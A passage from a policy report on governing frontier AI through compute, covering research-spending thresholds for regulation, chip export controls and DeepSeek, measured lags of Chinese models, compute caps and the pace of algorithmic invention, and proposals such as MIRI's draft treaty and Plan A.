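A government could apply duties to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, without measuring its models. SB 53 has a similar test based on revenue, but it applies only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold.

Research spending would be a better test than revenue, since a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. Officials can check last year's spending in audited accounts, so a company knows in advance whether the law covers it. The company also remains covered if it finds a method that needs a tenth of the compute. Under this rule, California could require a transparency report for every major Claude model, including the many that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

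Many of the risks also come from how a company works rather than from any one model. Its security determines whether thieves can copy its models, and its staff may use a powerful system for months before release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover them.

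Company-wide duties could include reporting on research as well as products. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that a company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It also proposes that independent evaluators inside the company check the figures. Anthropic proposes these measurements to inform the public, but a law could require them from every large developer.

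A spending test could miss a small developer that makes an important invention cheaply. Of the four breakthroughs discussed earlier, the Transformer, self-taught Go and GraphCast came from Google or Google DeepMind, which any spending test would cover. But AlexNet came from three researchers at the University of Toronto, whom a spending test would miss. Four well-known cases can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a spending test would cover many important inventions and miss some.

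If an invention's gain grows with compute, a small inventor gets less from it than a large company that adopts it later, so the first dangerous use might still happen at a company the law covers. Copying is a bigger gap in the law, because a small company that matched a dangerous language model with far less compute would be exempt. Wu's KataGo, for example, reached the level of Facebook's Go program with a fiftieth of the compute.

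### Four tests for each measure

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it hold when methods improve? | How could a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the plan | Partly, through cloud providers | No | Distil a stronger model |
| Pre-training loss | Roughly, by extending the curve from small runs | Only with access to the pretrained model and a shared test text | For pre-training only | Raise the loss without weakening the model |
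| Capability tests | Only as a forecast | Yes for released models, otherwise only with access | Yes | Hold back on the tests |
| Research spending | Yes, from past accounts | Yes, through audits | Yes, except for small developers | Split the spending between companies |

Planned compute and research spending are the only measures a developer knows with confidence before training. They suit duties that must start early, such as protecting a model from theft and telling the government about a planned run. During the run, the developer can watch the loss and pause if it falls faster than expected. Capability tests can then inform the decision to release the model or use it internally.

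A government that combined these measures would still have trouble regulating small developers. It could test their models after release and impose duties on the dangerous ones. This works if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it, but if people have been allowed to download the model, officials can't get the copies back.

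## Chip export controls when methods improve

Officials use chip export controls to stop a rival country from training a powerful model. If a new method cuts the compute needed to train one by 90%, the country may be able to do it with chips it already has. But companies with unrestricted access to chips can use the same method with far more compute.

### Access and performance effects

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown built a simple model of this situation, adapted from a 2020 study by Tucker and colleagues of methods that need less data. In the model, better methods and cheaper chips both have an access effect (existing results cost less to reproduce) and a performance effect (the same budget achieves more).

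The model has three kinds of developer: a large company that tries to advance the frontier, a mid-sized company that spends a lot but doesn't try to advance it, and a small group or individual. Each has a constant budget, learns of every new method, and can use only the models it trains itself.

As methods improve, a capability spreads to every developer, but the one with the most compute gets it first. Suppose a large company, a medium-sized company and a small group have training budgets of 10^24, 10^23 and 10^21 operations, and a capability takes 10^26 operations with today's method. If each new invention makes training ten times as efficient, the large company gets the capability after two inventions, the medium-sized company after three and the small group after five. By then, the large company's budget is equivalent to 10^29 operations with the old method, so the company has probably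 found other capabilities that nobody else has yet.

These inventions all have a constant gain. The next table compares one of them with an invention whose gain grows with compute as f(C) = (C/10^18)^(1/4), the function from the start of this report. The table gives the number of operations each developer would have needed to get the same result with the old method.

| Developer | Budget | Equivalent with a constant gain of 10 | Equivalent with the growing gain |
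|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Middling | 10^23 | 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Small | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^22 |

The large company still has ten times the middling company's effective compute if the gain is constant, but 21.5 times as much if the gain grows. With the growing gain, a result that took C operations now takes C/f(C) = 10^4.5 · C^(3/4), so a budget of B operations is equivalent to (B/10^4.5)^(4/3) operations of the old method. The ratio between two companies' effective compute is therefore the ratio between their budgets raised to the power 4/3, and 10^(4/3) is 21.5. The curves that Gundlach's team fitted for the LSTM and the Transformer give a slightly higher power of 1.39, which makes a tenfold gap 24-fold.

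If export controls hold a country to a tenth of its rivals' compute, an invention of either kind still improves the country's models. In the table, the growing gain makes them 46 times as efficient, but the country falls further behind its rivals. Whether the controls have failed depends on whether the country's absolute or relative position matters more.

### What narrows the lead and what widens it

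The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a useful ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A company with a hundred times the compute can't do much better than that, so each new method helps only the developers who haven't reached the ceiling. Diminishing returns also shrink the advantage, but less. At the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach's team measured, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss 24% further above the floor than the leader's, whatever the method's coefficient. As both developers approach the floor, that 24% becomes a smaller difference in loss.

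Publication also helps the followers in the model, which assumes that everyone learns of each invention. Released weights help them much more, because a developer that downloads a finished AI model doesn't need the compute to train it. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 for commercial use, which let anyone with a modest computer run a model that only a large company could have trained.

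The lead widens because the large companies' budgets have grown faster than other developers' and because the leaders have stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. If a leader's compute grows fourfold a year and a follower's twofold, a tenfold gap becomes 40-fold in two years. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, so other companies learn its methods through leaks or departing staff, or discover them independently.

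Export controls are meant to widen the gap in compute between American and Chinese companies. A Chinese company may have the money to expand as fast as an American one, but it can't legally buy all the chips it wants.

### The case of DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a pretrained model released a month earlier, and said V3 cost about $6 million to train. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to use limited compute more efficiently.

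The claim that cheap inventions defeat export controls rests on three premises:

1. The restricted country gets the invention, by making it or by learning of it.
2. The country gains as much from the invention at its smaller scale as its rivals do at theirs.
3. The controls exist to keep the country from ever reaching a given capability, rather than to keep it behind.

The claim fails if only the first two of these hold, because equal gains leave the gap between the two sides unchanged.

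Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had already called for stricter controls, but much of his case consists of figures that readers can check against other evidence.

He began by noting that Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better than DeepSeek's V3, 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay. DeepSeek had trained V3 only in November and December, and he described it as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. He guessed that methods were improving about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the scaling curve. On that basis, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. DeepSeek's saving was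 probably smaller. At the slower rate of 2.7-fold a year that Ho's team estimated in 2024, the expected saving would be about fivefold, still close to what DeepSeek achieved.

Epoch AI gives a more favorable account of V3, saying that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the compute of comparable models and that V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B, which was about five months older. But a critic of the MIRI study called Llama 3 405B inefficiently trained, so part of the tenfold difference may come from the choice of comparison.

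The $6 million covered only V3's training run. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and guesses that the major American companies had two to three times as many. DeepSeek's chips were reportedly a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. The United States had banned exports of the H100 to China from the start of its controls, had allowed the H800 until October 2023 and still allowed the H20, which is less suited to training. Any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the controls. If these reports are right, V3 is poor evidence that a company can do without large numbers of chips.

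### Whether the restricted country gets the invention

DeepSeek invented several of its methods itself. Amodei praised its more efficient way of storing a model's intermediate results, and he thought the company had taken mixture-of-experts models further than anyone else had. He expected American companies to adopt whatever they hadn't already discovered. So in this case the restricted country had the methods first, and its rivals learned of them from DeepSeek's publications.

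DeepSeek's R1 shows how little protection secrecy gives. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and DeepSeek reproduced the result in about four months. Amodei thought R1 was probably very cheap to make once DeepSeek had V3, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains.

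The assumption that a restricted country gets the invention therefore seems fairly safe for China, which has excellent engineers and several companies near the frontier, but it may be less safe than it was. Chinese developers publish much of their work and American developers publish little, so the Americans can use the best published ideas as well as their own secret ones. If an American company's advantage comes from many small secret improvements, as McCandlish believes Anthropic's does, a rival has to rediscover each one.

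### Whether it gains as much with fewer chips

Epoch AI expects V3's main innovations to work at the largest scales too. If they do, they would have a strong performance effect and give companies with more chips a reason to spend more, whereas distillation mostly has an access effect. The published estimates for mixture-of-experts models suggest the gain from using them grows with compute. If so, an American company that adopted DeepSeek's design for a run ten times the size of V3's would have gained more from it than DeepSeek did.

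Amodei claims that better methods make chips more valuable, because companies use the savings from a better method to train a smarter model for the same money or more. This fits the history so far. By Epoch AI's count, spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving. But the pattern could end. American spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then fell, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. If most of the demand for AI were met in the same way, a better method would reduce the demand for chips, and a country with few of them would catch up.

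If smaller developers gained much less from new methods, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as American companies expanded. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag for models whose weights anyone can download, which include many leading Chinese models. For each one, he found the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high on an index of benchmarks and counted the days between the two releases.

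| Model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

By this measure, the lag of the best Chinese models halved between R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026. A month later, Amazon was much further behind, even though it can buy as many chips as it can afford. Access to chips is therefore not the only thing that determines how far behind a company is.

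Other measurements give longer lags. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch also estimates that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the frontier by four months since January 2026. All these measurements use public models, so they leave out any lead that American companies have in models they haven't released.

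Press reports usually give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Business Today (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9% for May and 6% for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. These numbers almost certainly come from different scales. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 in early December and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. That 8% difference corresponds to 93 days.

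Benchmarks can also miss a change in how useful the models are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it above every American model except Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

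A lag in time corresponds very roughly to a gap in compute. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year on both sides and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is then ln(10)/ln(12) years behind, or 11 months. R1's lag of 130 days corresponds to a 2.4-fold gap, close to Amodei's guess about DeepSeek's chips. On these assumptions, its developer's chips are roughly enough to explain R1's performance without any special invention. Epoch AI's average of seven months corresponds to a gap of about fourfold, and the 93 days to one of about twofold.

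By the same formula, faster progress shortens the lag. If methods improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the developer with a tenth of the compute is less than nine months behind. Its share of effective compute is unchanged, but the whole field reaches each level of capability sooner.

Amodei expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres, and he expected good reasoning models to soon become too expensive for several companies to make. The second forecast has held up badly. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot made the model by adding substantially more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3's existing base. If American companies did pull ahead in chips, Moonshot made up for it in some other way.

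### Learning from American models

Distillation is one such way. Even if an invention's gain grows with compute, a company with few chips can use distillation to copy some of the results of a company that has many.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, reinforcement-learning tasks bought from American suppliers and help from American models. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and because companies can do something about it. They also point out that a follower who depends on American models would slow down if American companies did.

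OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to block distillation, apparently with some success. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu (Z.AI) missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation.

The same article contains some of the best recent evidence for Brookings' view. In November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. A company that is short of chips has good reason to develop such a design. But the comparison is Zhipu's own and is about model size, so we can't tell from it how much training compute the design saved.

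### A permanent barrier or a lead

Export controls meant to permanently keep a particular capability from a country will fail as methods improve. If the compute needed for the capability falls threefold to sixfold a year, a country held to a tenth of today's requirement will be able to train it in 15 to 25 months. Holding the country to a hundredth would only double the delay, and might be far harder to enforce.

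Most defenders of the controls have a different purpose. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead, and above all to prevent China from gaining military dominance. He argued that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. They might then use it to build still better AI and make their lead permanent. On this view, a delay of a year or two could be decisive, even if China later reaches the level America has left behind.

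How much a lead helps depends on the capability. In a contest such as a war or a court case, a small advantage can decide the outcome. In computer security, Pilz and colleagues suggest, the leader could use its better models to find and repair weaknesses before others exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one had designed. That kind of danger depends on how soon the weaker developer reaches the necessary level, which export controls can only postpone.

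Amodei accepted that controls can't keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, since $1 billion of trade is easy to hide, but said that they could stop $100 billion. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 operations to train, which raises a problem for his argument. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could do such a training run in about two months. DeepSeek's reported fleet would have needed longer, because it included slower chips, but a company could still do a run of that size with the number of chips that Amodei thought smugglers could supply. The controls would then have to work mainly by limiting a company's other uses of chips, such as running experiments and serving customers.

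### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. A data centre in Malaysia could legally buy Nvidia processors and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet, without the chips entering China.

American policy on chip exports has shifted back and forth. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, relaxed its policy on direct sales. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS had presumed it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but now decides case by case under strict conditions. In May 2026, BIS (2026) stated that exporters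 needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company used them.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers rented compute. BIS's announcement says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

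"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one.

The strongest evidence that efficient methods have not made large numbers of chips unnecessary is how Chinese companies have reacted to the prospect of losing access to them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, people familiar with the company told The Business Times. The new rule could also push Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes an industry under pressure from both the chip rule and the crackdown on distillation.

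Doubling the interval between releases would moderately increase the lag. Until a company releases a new model, its lag grows by a day each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro's, for example, went from 64 to 93 days in 29 days. If Moonshot launched every model two months behind the frontier, with releases six months apart, its lag would average five months. With releases a year apart, it would average eight months and reach fourteen just before each launch. The real effect could be larger, because a company with less compute might also launch weaker models. It could be smaller for China as a whole if other companies released models in between, or if Moonshot found chips elsewhere. The forecast comes from unnamed people, and the deadline for existing data centres is more than two months away.

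The short lag of late 2026 is therefore a poor test of whether export controls can work, because Chinese companies kept up while they could still rent American chips and learn from American models. If the lag stays at two or three months through 2027 with access to both largely cut off, the case against the controls will be much stronger than it was after R1.

Even a well-enforced rule leaves room for smaller projects. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s could repeat V3's training run in a little over four months. A company could also rent that many in each of several unlinked data centres. These would be of little use for a single enormous run but would support many separate experiments.

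## Caps on compute and the pace of invention

Researchers need chips to test new methods as well as to train finished models, so a government that limits compute might also slow invention. If limits do slow invention, a compute cap stays effective for a long time, because the methods that would weaken it arrive slowly. If researchers can invent just as well with few chips, the government has to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research.

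A cap on training runs covers only part of the compute that goes into a model. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that before the final run, companies do experiments at many scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. A rule that forbids single runs above 10^24 operations would still let a company do a thousand runs of 10^23.

### What past inventions took to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 pre-training improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. He works at MIRI, which wants governments to restrict AI research. For each improvement, he added up the operations used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the chips. The table gives six of his examples, with chip speed converted into H100 equivalents.

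| Improvement | Purpose | Total operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Architecture | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts the parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Normalises signals in the network | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |
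| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the Transformer's comparison of words | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |

Nine of the 36 inventions took a negligible number of operations to develop. Several of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to check the result. However, they sometimes needed many chips at once.

Barnett then asked how many of the improvements would have been possible under a cap. About half took fewer operations than training GPT-2 (roughly 10^21), and about half took no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The hardware cap also allows more computation than it might seem to, since eight H100s running at 40% of full speed perform 10^21 operations in under four days and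 10^23 in a year.

Excluding the nine methods that needed little compute, the number of operations used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The amount of hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as getting better chips. If these trends continue, the median method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and, again excluding methods that need little compute, 10^24 operations. Barnett thinks caps near those levels might then slow invention.

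The compute that researchers used is a poor guide to how much they needed. Those at rich companies had little reason to use less, and under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. But Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm a method at scale, and everything companies kept secret. His figure for the Transformer is less than twice the compute of the large model's final run, although one of the Transformer's inventors tested "countless" variants.

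He also counts every invention equally, so half of the inventions could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of text, produced 88% of the gain up to 2023. The Transformer would have fitted easily under either cap, but the better balance took far more compute to find. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models to find it, then confirmed it by training a model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took about 6 × 10^23 operations. At 10^20 operations, the new balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2, so researchers limited to GPT-2's compute could easily have overlooked it.

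### Whether small experiments reveal a good method

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort improvements into compute-independent and compute-dependent advances, which are much the same as scale-invariant and scale-dependent improvements. They used earlier papers to estimate the gain from each advance, then tested five of the advances on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

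| Advance | Type | Gain estimated from earlier papers | Measured gain, smaller model | Measured gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
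| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

FlashAttention and multi-query attention have estimated gains of 1 because they save time or memory instead of operations. Multi-query attention lets a trained Transformer produce text up to 12 times faster.

The largest estimated gains all come from compute-dependent advances. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a summary by a member of Sanderson's team, puts their share at perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That figure makes sense only if we compare the multipliers directly. If we compare their logarithms, the gains in the table put the share at 86 to 89%, almost the same as Gundlach's team found for scale-dependent changes. The Transformer dominates both results, so they are not fully independent. Sanderson's team also took the Transformer's gain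 from the 2017 translation results, and part of that margin came from training techniques that any network could have used.

The experiments are weaker evidence. The compute-dependent advances went from clearly harmful to roughly neutral as the model grew, but neither helped. The compute-independent gains shrank, with the combined gain from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention falling from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one. Two models this close in size can't establish a trend. Each run stopped after 50,000 steps, when full training takes about 600,000, so some of the gain may just be a faster start. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls may slow progress but can't stop it, and the measured gains do show that researchers can improve small models with few chips.

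Forethought gives one reason large runs would make good methods easier to find. Researchers usually test a rough version of a new method against an old one that others have spent years tuning. Suppose the new method has the growing gain from earlier, (C/10^18)^(1/4), and the rough version wastes two-thirds of its compute. At 10^20 operations, the true gain of 3.2 shrinks to about 1.05, which looks like no improvement. At 10^24, the true gain is 32, and the researcher still sees a tenfold improvement. In Forethought's example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM about 100-fold at 2026 scales, instead of 1,000-fold, so researchers could not have missed it for long.

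Tom Davidson disagreed with Josephson, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that methods have kept improving even though few experiments use frontier-scale compute. The work of Gundlach's team supports him, since their small runs were enough to show that the Transformer's curve was steeper than the LSTM's, though not how much difference that would make at large scale. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers have. Scher (2026) also notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that engineers at such companies report that many ideas that do well in small tests fail at scale.

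A cap would therefore probably delay the confirmation of a new method more than its discovery, and the effect would depend heavily on the level of the cap. Under a cap of 10^21 operations, researchers would struggle to tell a great scale-dependent idea from a mediocre one. Under a cap of 10^24, they could run an experiment with about 75 times the compute of the 2023 models for which Gundlach's team calculated a total gain in the thousands.

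### AI labour and research compute at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides more recent evidence and has led to a dispute about how much research compute contributes to progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

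Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

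Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes the work of people and AI systems. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much research compute. If it does, the pace is multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies that split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to the additional research compute.

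This calculation assumes that each additional chip costs Anthropic as much as the last one. If the company had to pay rising prices or take chips from customers, it would have added less research compute, and more of the credit would go to AI labour. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles. That increase is steep but possible when every large AI company wants the same chips.

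*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold increase in research compute would by itself raise the pace of progress 1.9-fold, the full increase that METR estimates. But Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly before October 2025, when progress was steadier, so only growth above that earlier trend can explain an acceleration. Much of the new spending may also have gone on serving customers. Outsiders would need several years of figures for research compute alone to tell whether it explains the acceleration.

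The answer matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress crosses this threshold only if the doubling is plausibly due to AI and not to growth in compute or other inputs.

The dispute matters less than it seems to for a government that wants to slow invention, because AI systems that do research also need chips. A company that loses chips can run fewer experiments and also loses some of its research labour. The more of the research AI does, the more closely the pace of invention should follow the total compute available for research. Tadepalli favours rules that restrict research compute, and METR's explanation would also support them, provided that the rules count the chips used to run these AI systems.

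### A cap of 10^24 operations and a ban on research

MIRI has drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how such a system would work. Governments would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes it easier to train a model across scattered chips. People could keep using existing models, and each country would let others verify that it was complying.

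The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability will keep falling steadily under the cap, by about threefold a year. MIRI concludes that the cap also requires a ban on some research, a ban that the draft itself calls "controversial and normally a bad idea".

Forethought's first policy conclusion is that this ban may be less necessary than MIRI thinks. If most past gains depended on scale, much of the threefold improvement happened because training runs kept growing, and it would not continue under a cap that stopped that growth. The next table gives the time until developers could use 10^24 operations to reach a capability level that takes 10^26 today, assuming that models become too dangerous at that level.

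| Yearly progress under the cap | Basis for the rate | Years until 10^24 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Patel and Han's small models, including better data | 10 |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought's correction for runs held at 10^18 operations | 7 |
| 3-fold | MIRI's draft agreement | 4 |
| 60-fold | The highest estimate for catching up | 1.1 |

Even 1.9-fold may be too fast, since nearly all the progress at that fixed scale came from the Transformer, and there may not be another invention like it. Forethought warns that the estimate could also be too slow. Researchers have only recently had enough compute to explore methods that work at today's scales, so the next decade of inventions could be quite different from the last.

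If progress under the cap is fast, governments would have to lower the cap and monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett writes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, and expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The low rates in the table are plausible, but if a government relied on them and they proved too low, it could not undo the inventions. This irreversibility is the best argument for a ban, even if Forethought's analysis is right.

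A ban would be hard to enforce, however. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, automated review of research code and auditors who work full-time inside companies, but he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. Large-scale tests are easier to detect, so a ban would work better against scale-dependent inventions, which researchers have to confirm with many chips, than against inventions that help at every scale. The latter are the most likely to make a cap of 10^24 obsolete.

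A ban could still slow research without catching everyone. Scher points out that perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and that most people and companies obey the law. He guesses informally that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If invention slowed in proportion, the four years in the third row would become more than forty. The guess is speculative, and it would fail if AI systems took over the research, because they are easy to copy and easier to hide than human researchers.

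### More compute and public research

*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, recommends an approach called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. According to Forethought, the largest training runs would still grow from 10^26 operations now to 10^32 in 2035, while methods would improve more slowly than they do today.

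The plan requires developers to use a million times more compute without finding many better methods. Forethought's second conclusion is that this will be harder than the plan's designers expect if gains depend on scale. The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is compute, so a million-fold increase in compute would make it 48 times larger. If an undiscovered method scaled the same way and saved a factor of 2 at 10^26 operations, it would save nearly a factor of 100 at 10^32. Researchers would probably find it even without looking for it. Larger runs could also make new kinds of improvement possible.

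If that happened, a company could far exceed the capability planned for that year while staying within the deal's compute limit. The parties would then need rules about which methods a company may use in a large run, as well as how large the run can be. Public research would at least let regulators learn of a new method as soon as other researchers did.

Publication creates a different problem, because it gives every new method to anyone who trains models secretly. Plan A would be safest from secret projects if the gains from new methods depend on scale, because one with few chips would then gain much less from a published method than the monitored companies would. However, that is also the case in which progress at the frontier is hardest to hold back.

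How long the arrangement could last depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes. In December 2026, backslashN argued that Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute was bad news for Plan A. The plan's designers had considered it safe to publish methods because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less compute than people thought, smaller clusters outside the monitoring system might soon be enough. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, argued that frontier models need less compute and that better training methods may be easier to find, so secret projects would be easier than the designers had assumed and the pause could not last as long.

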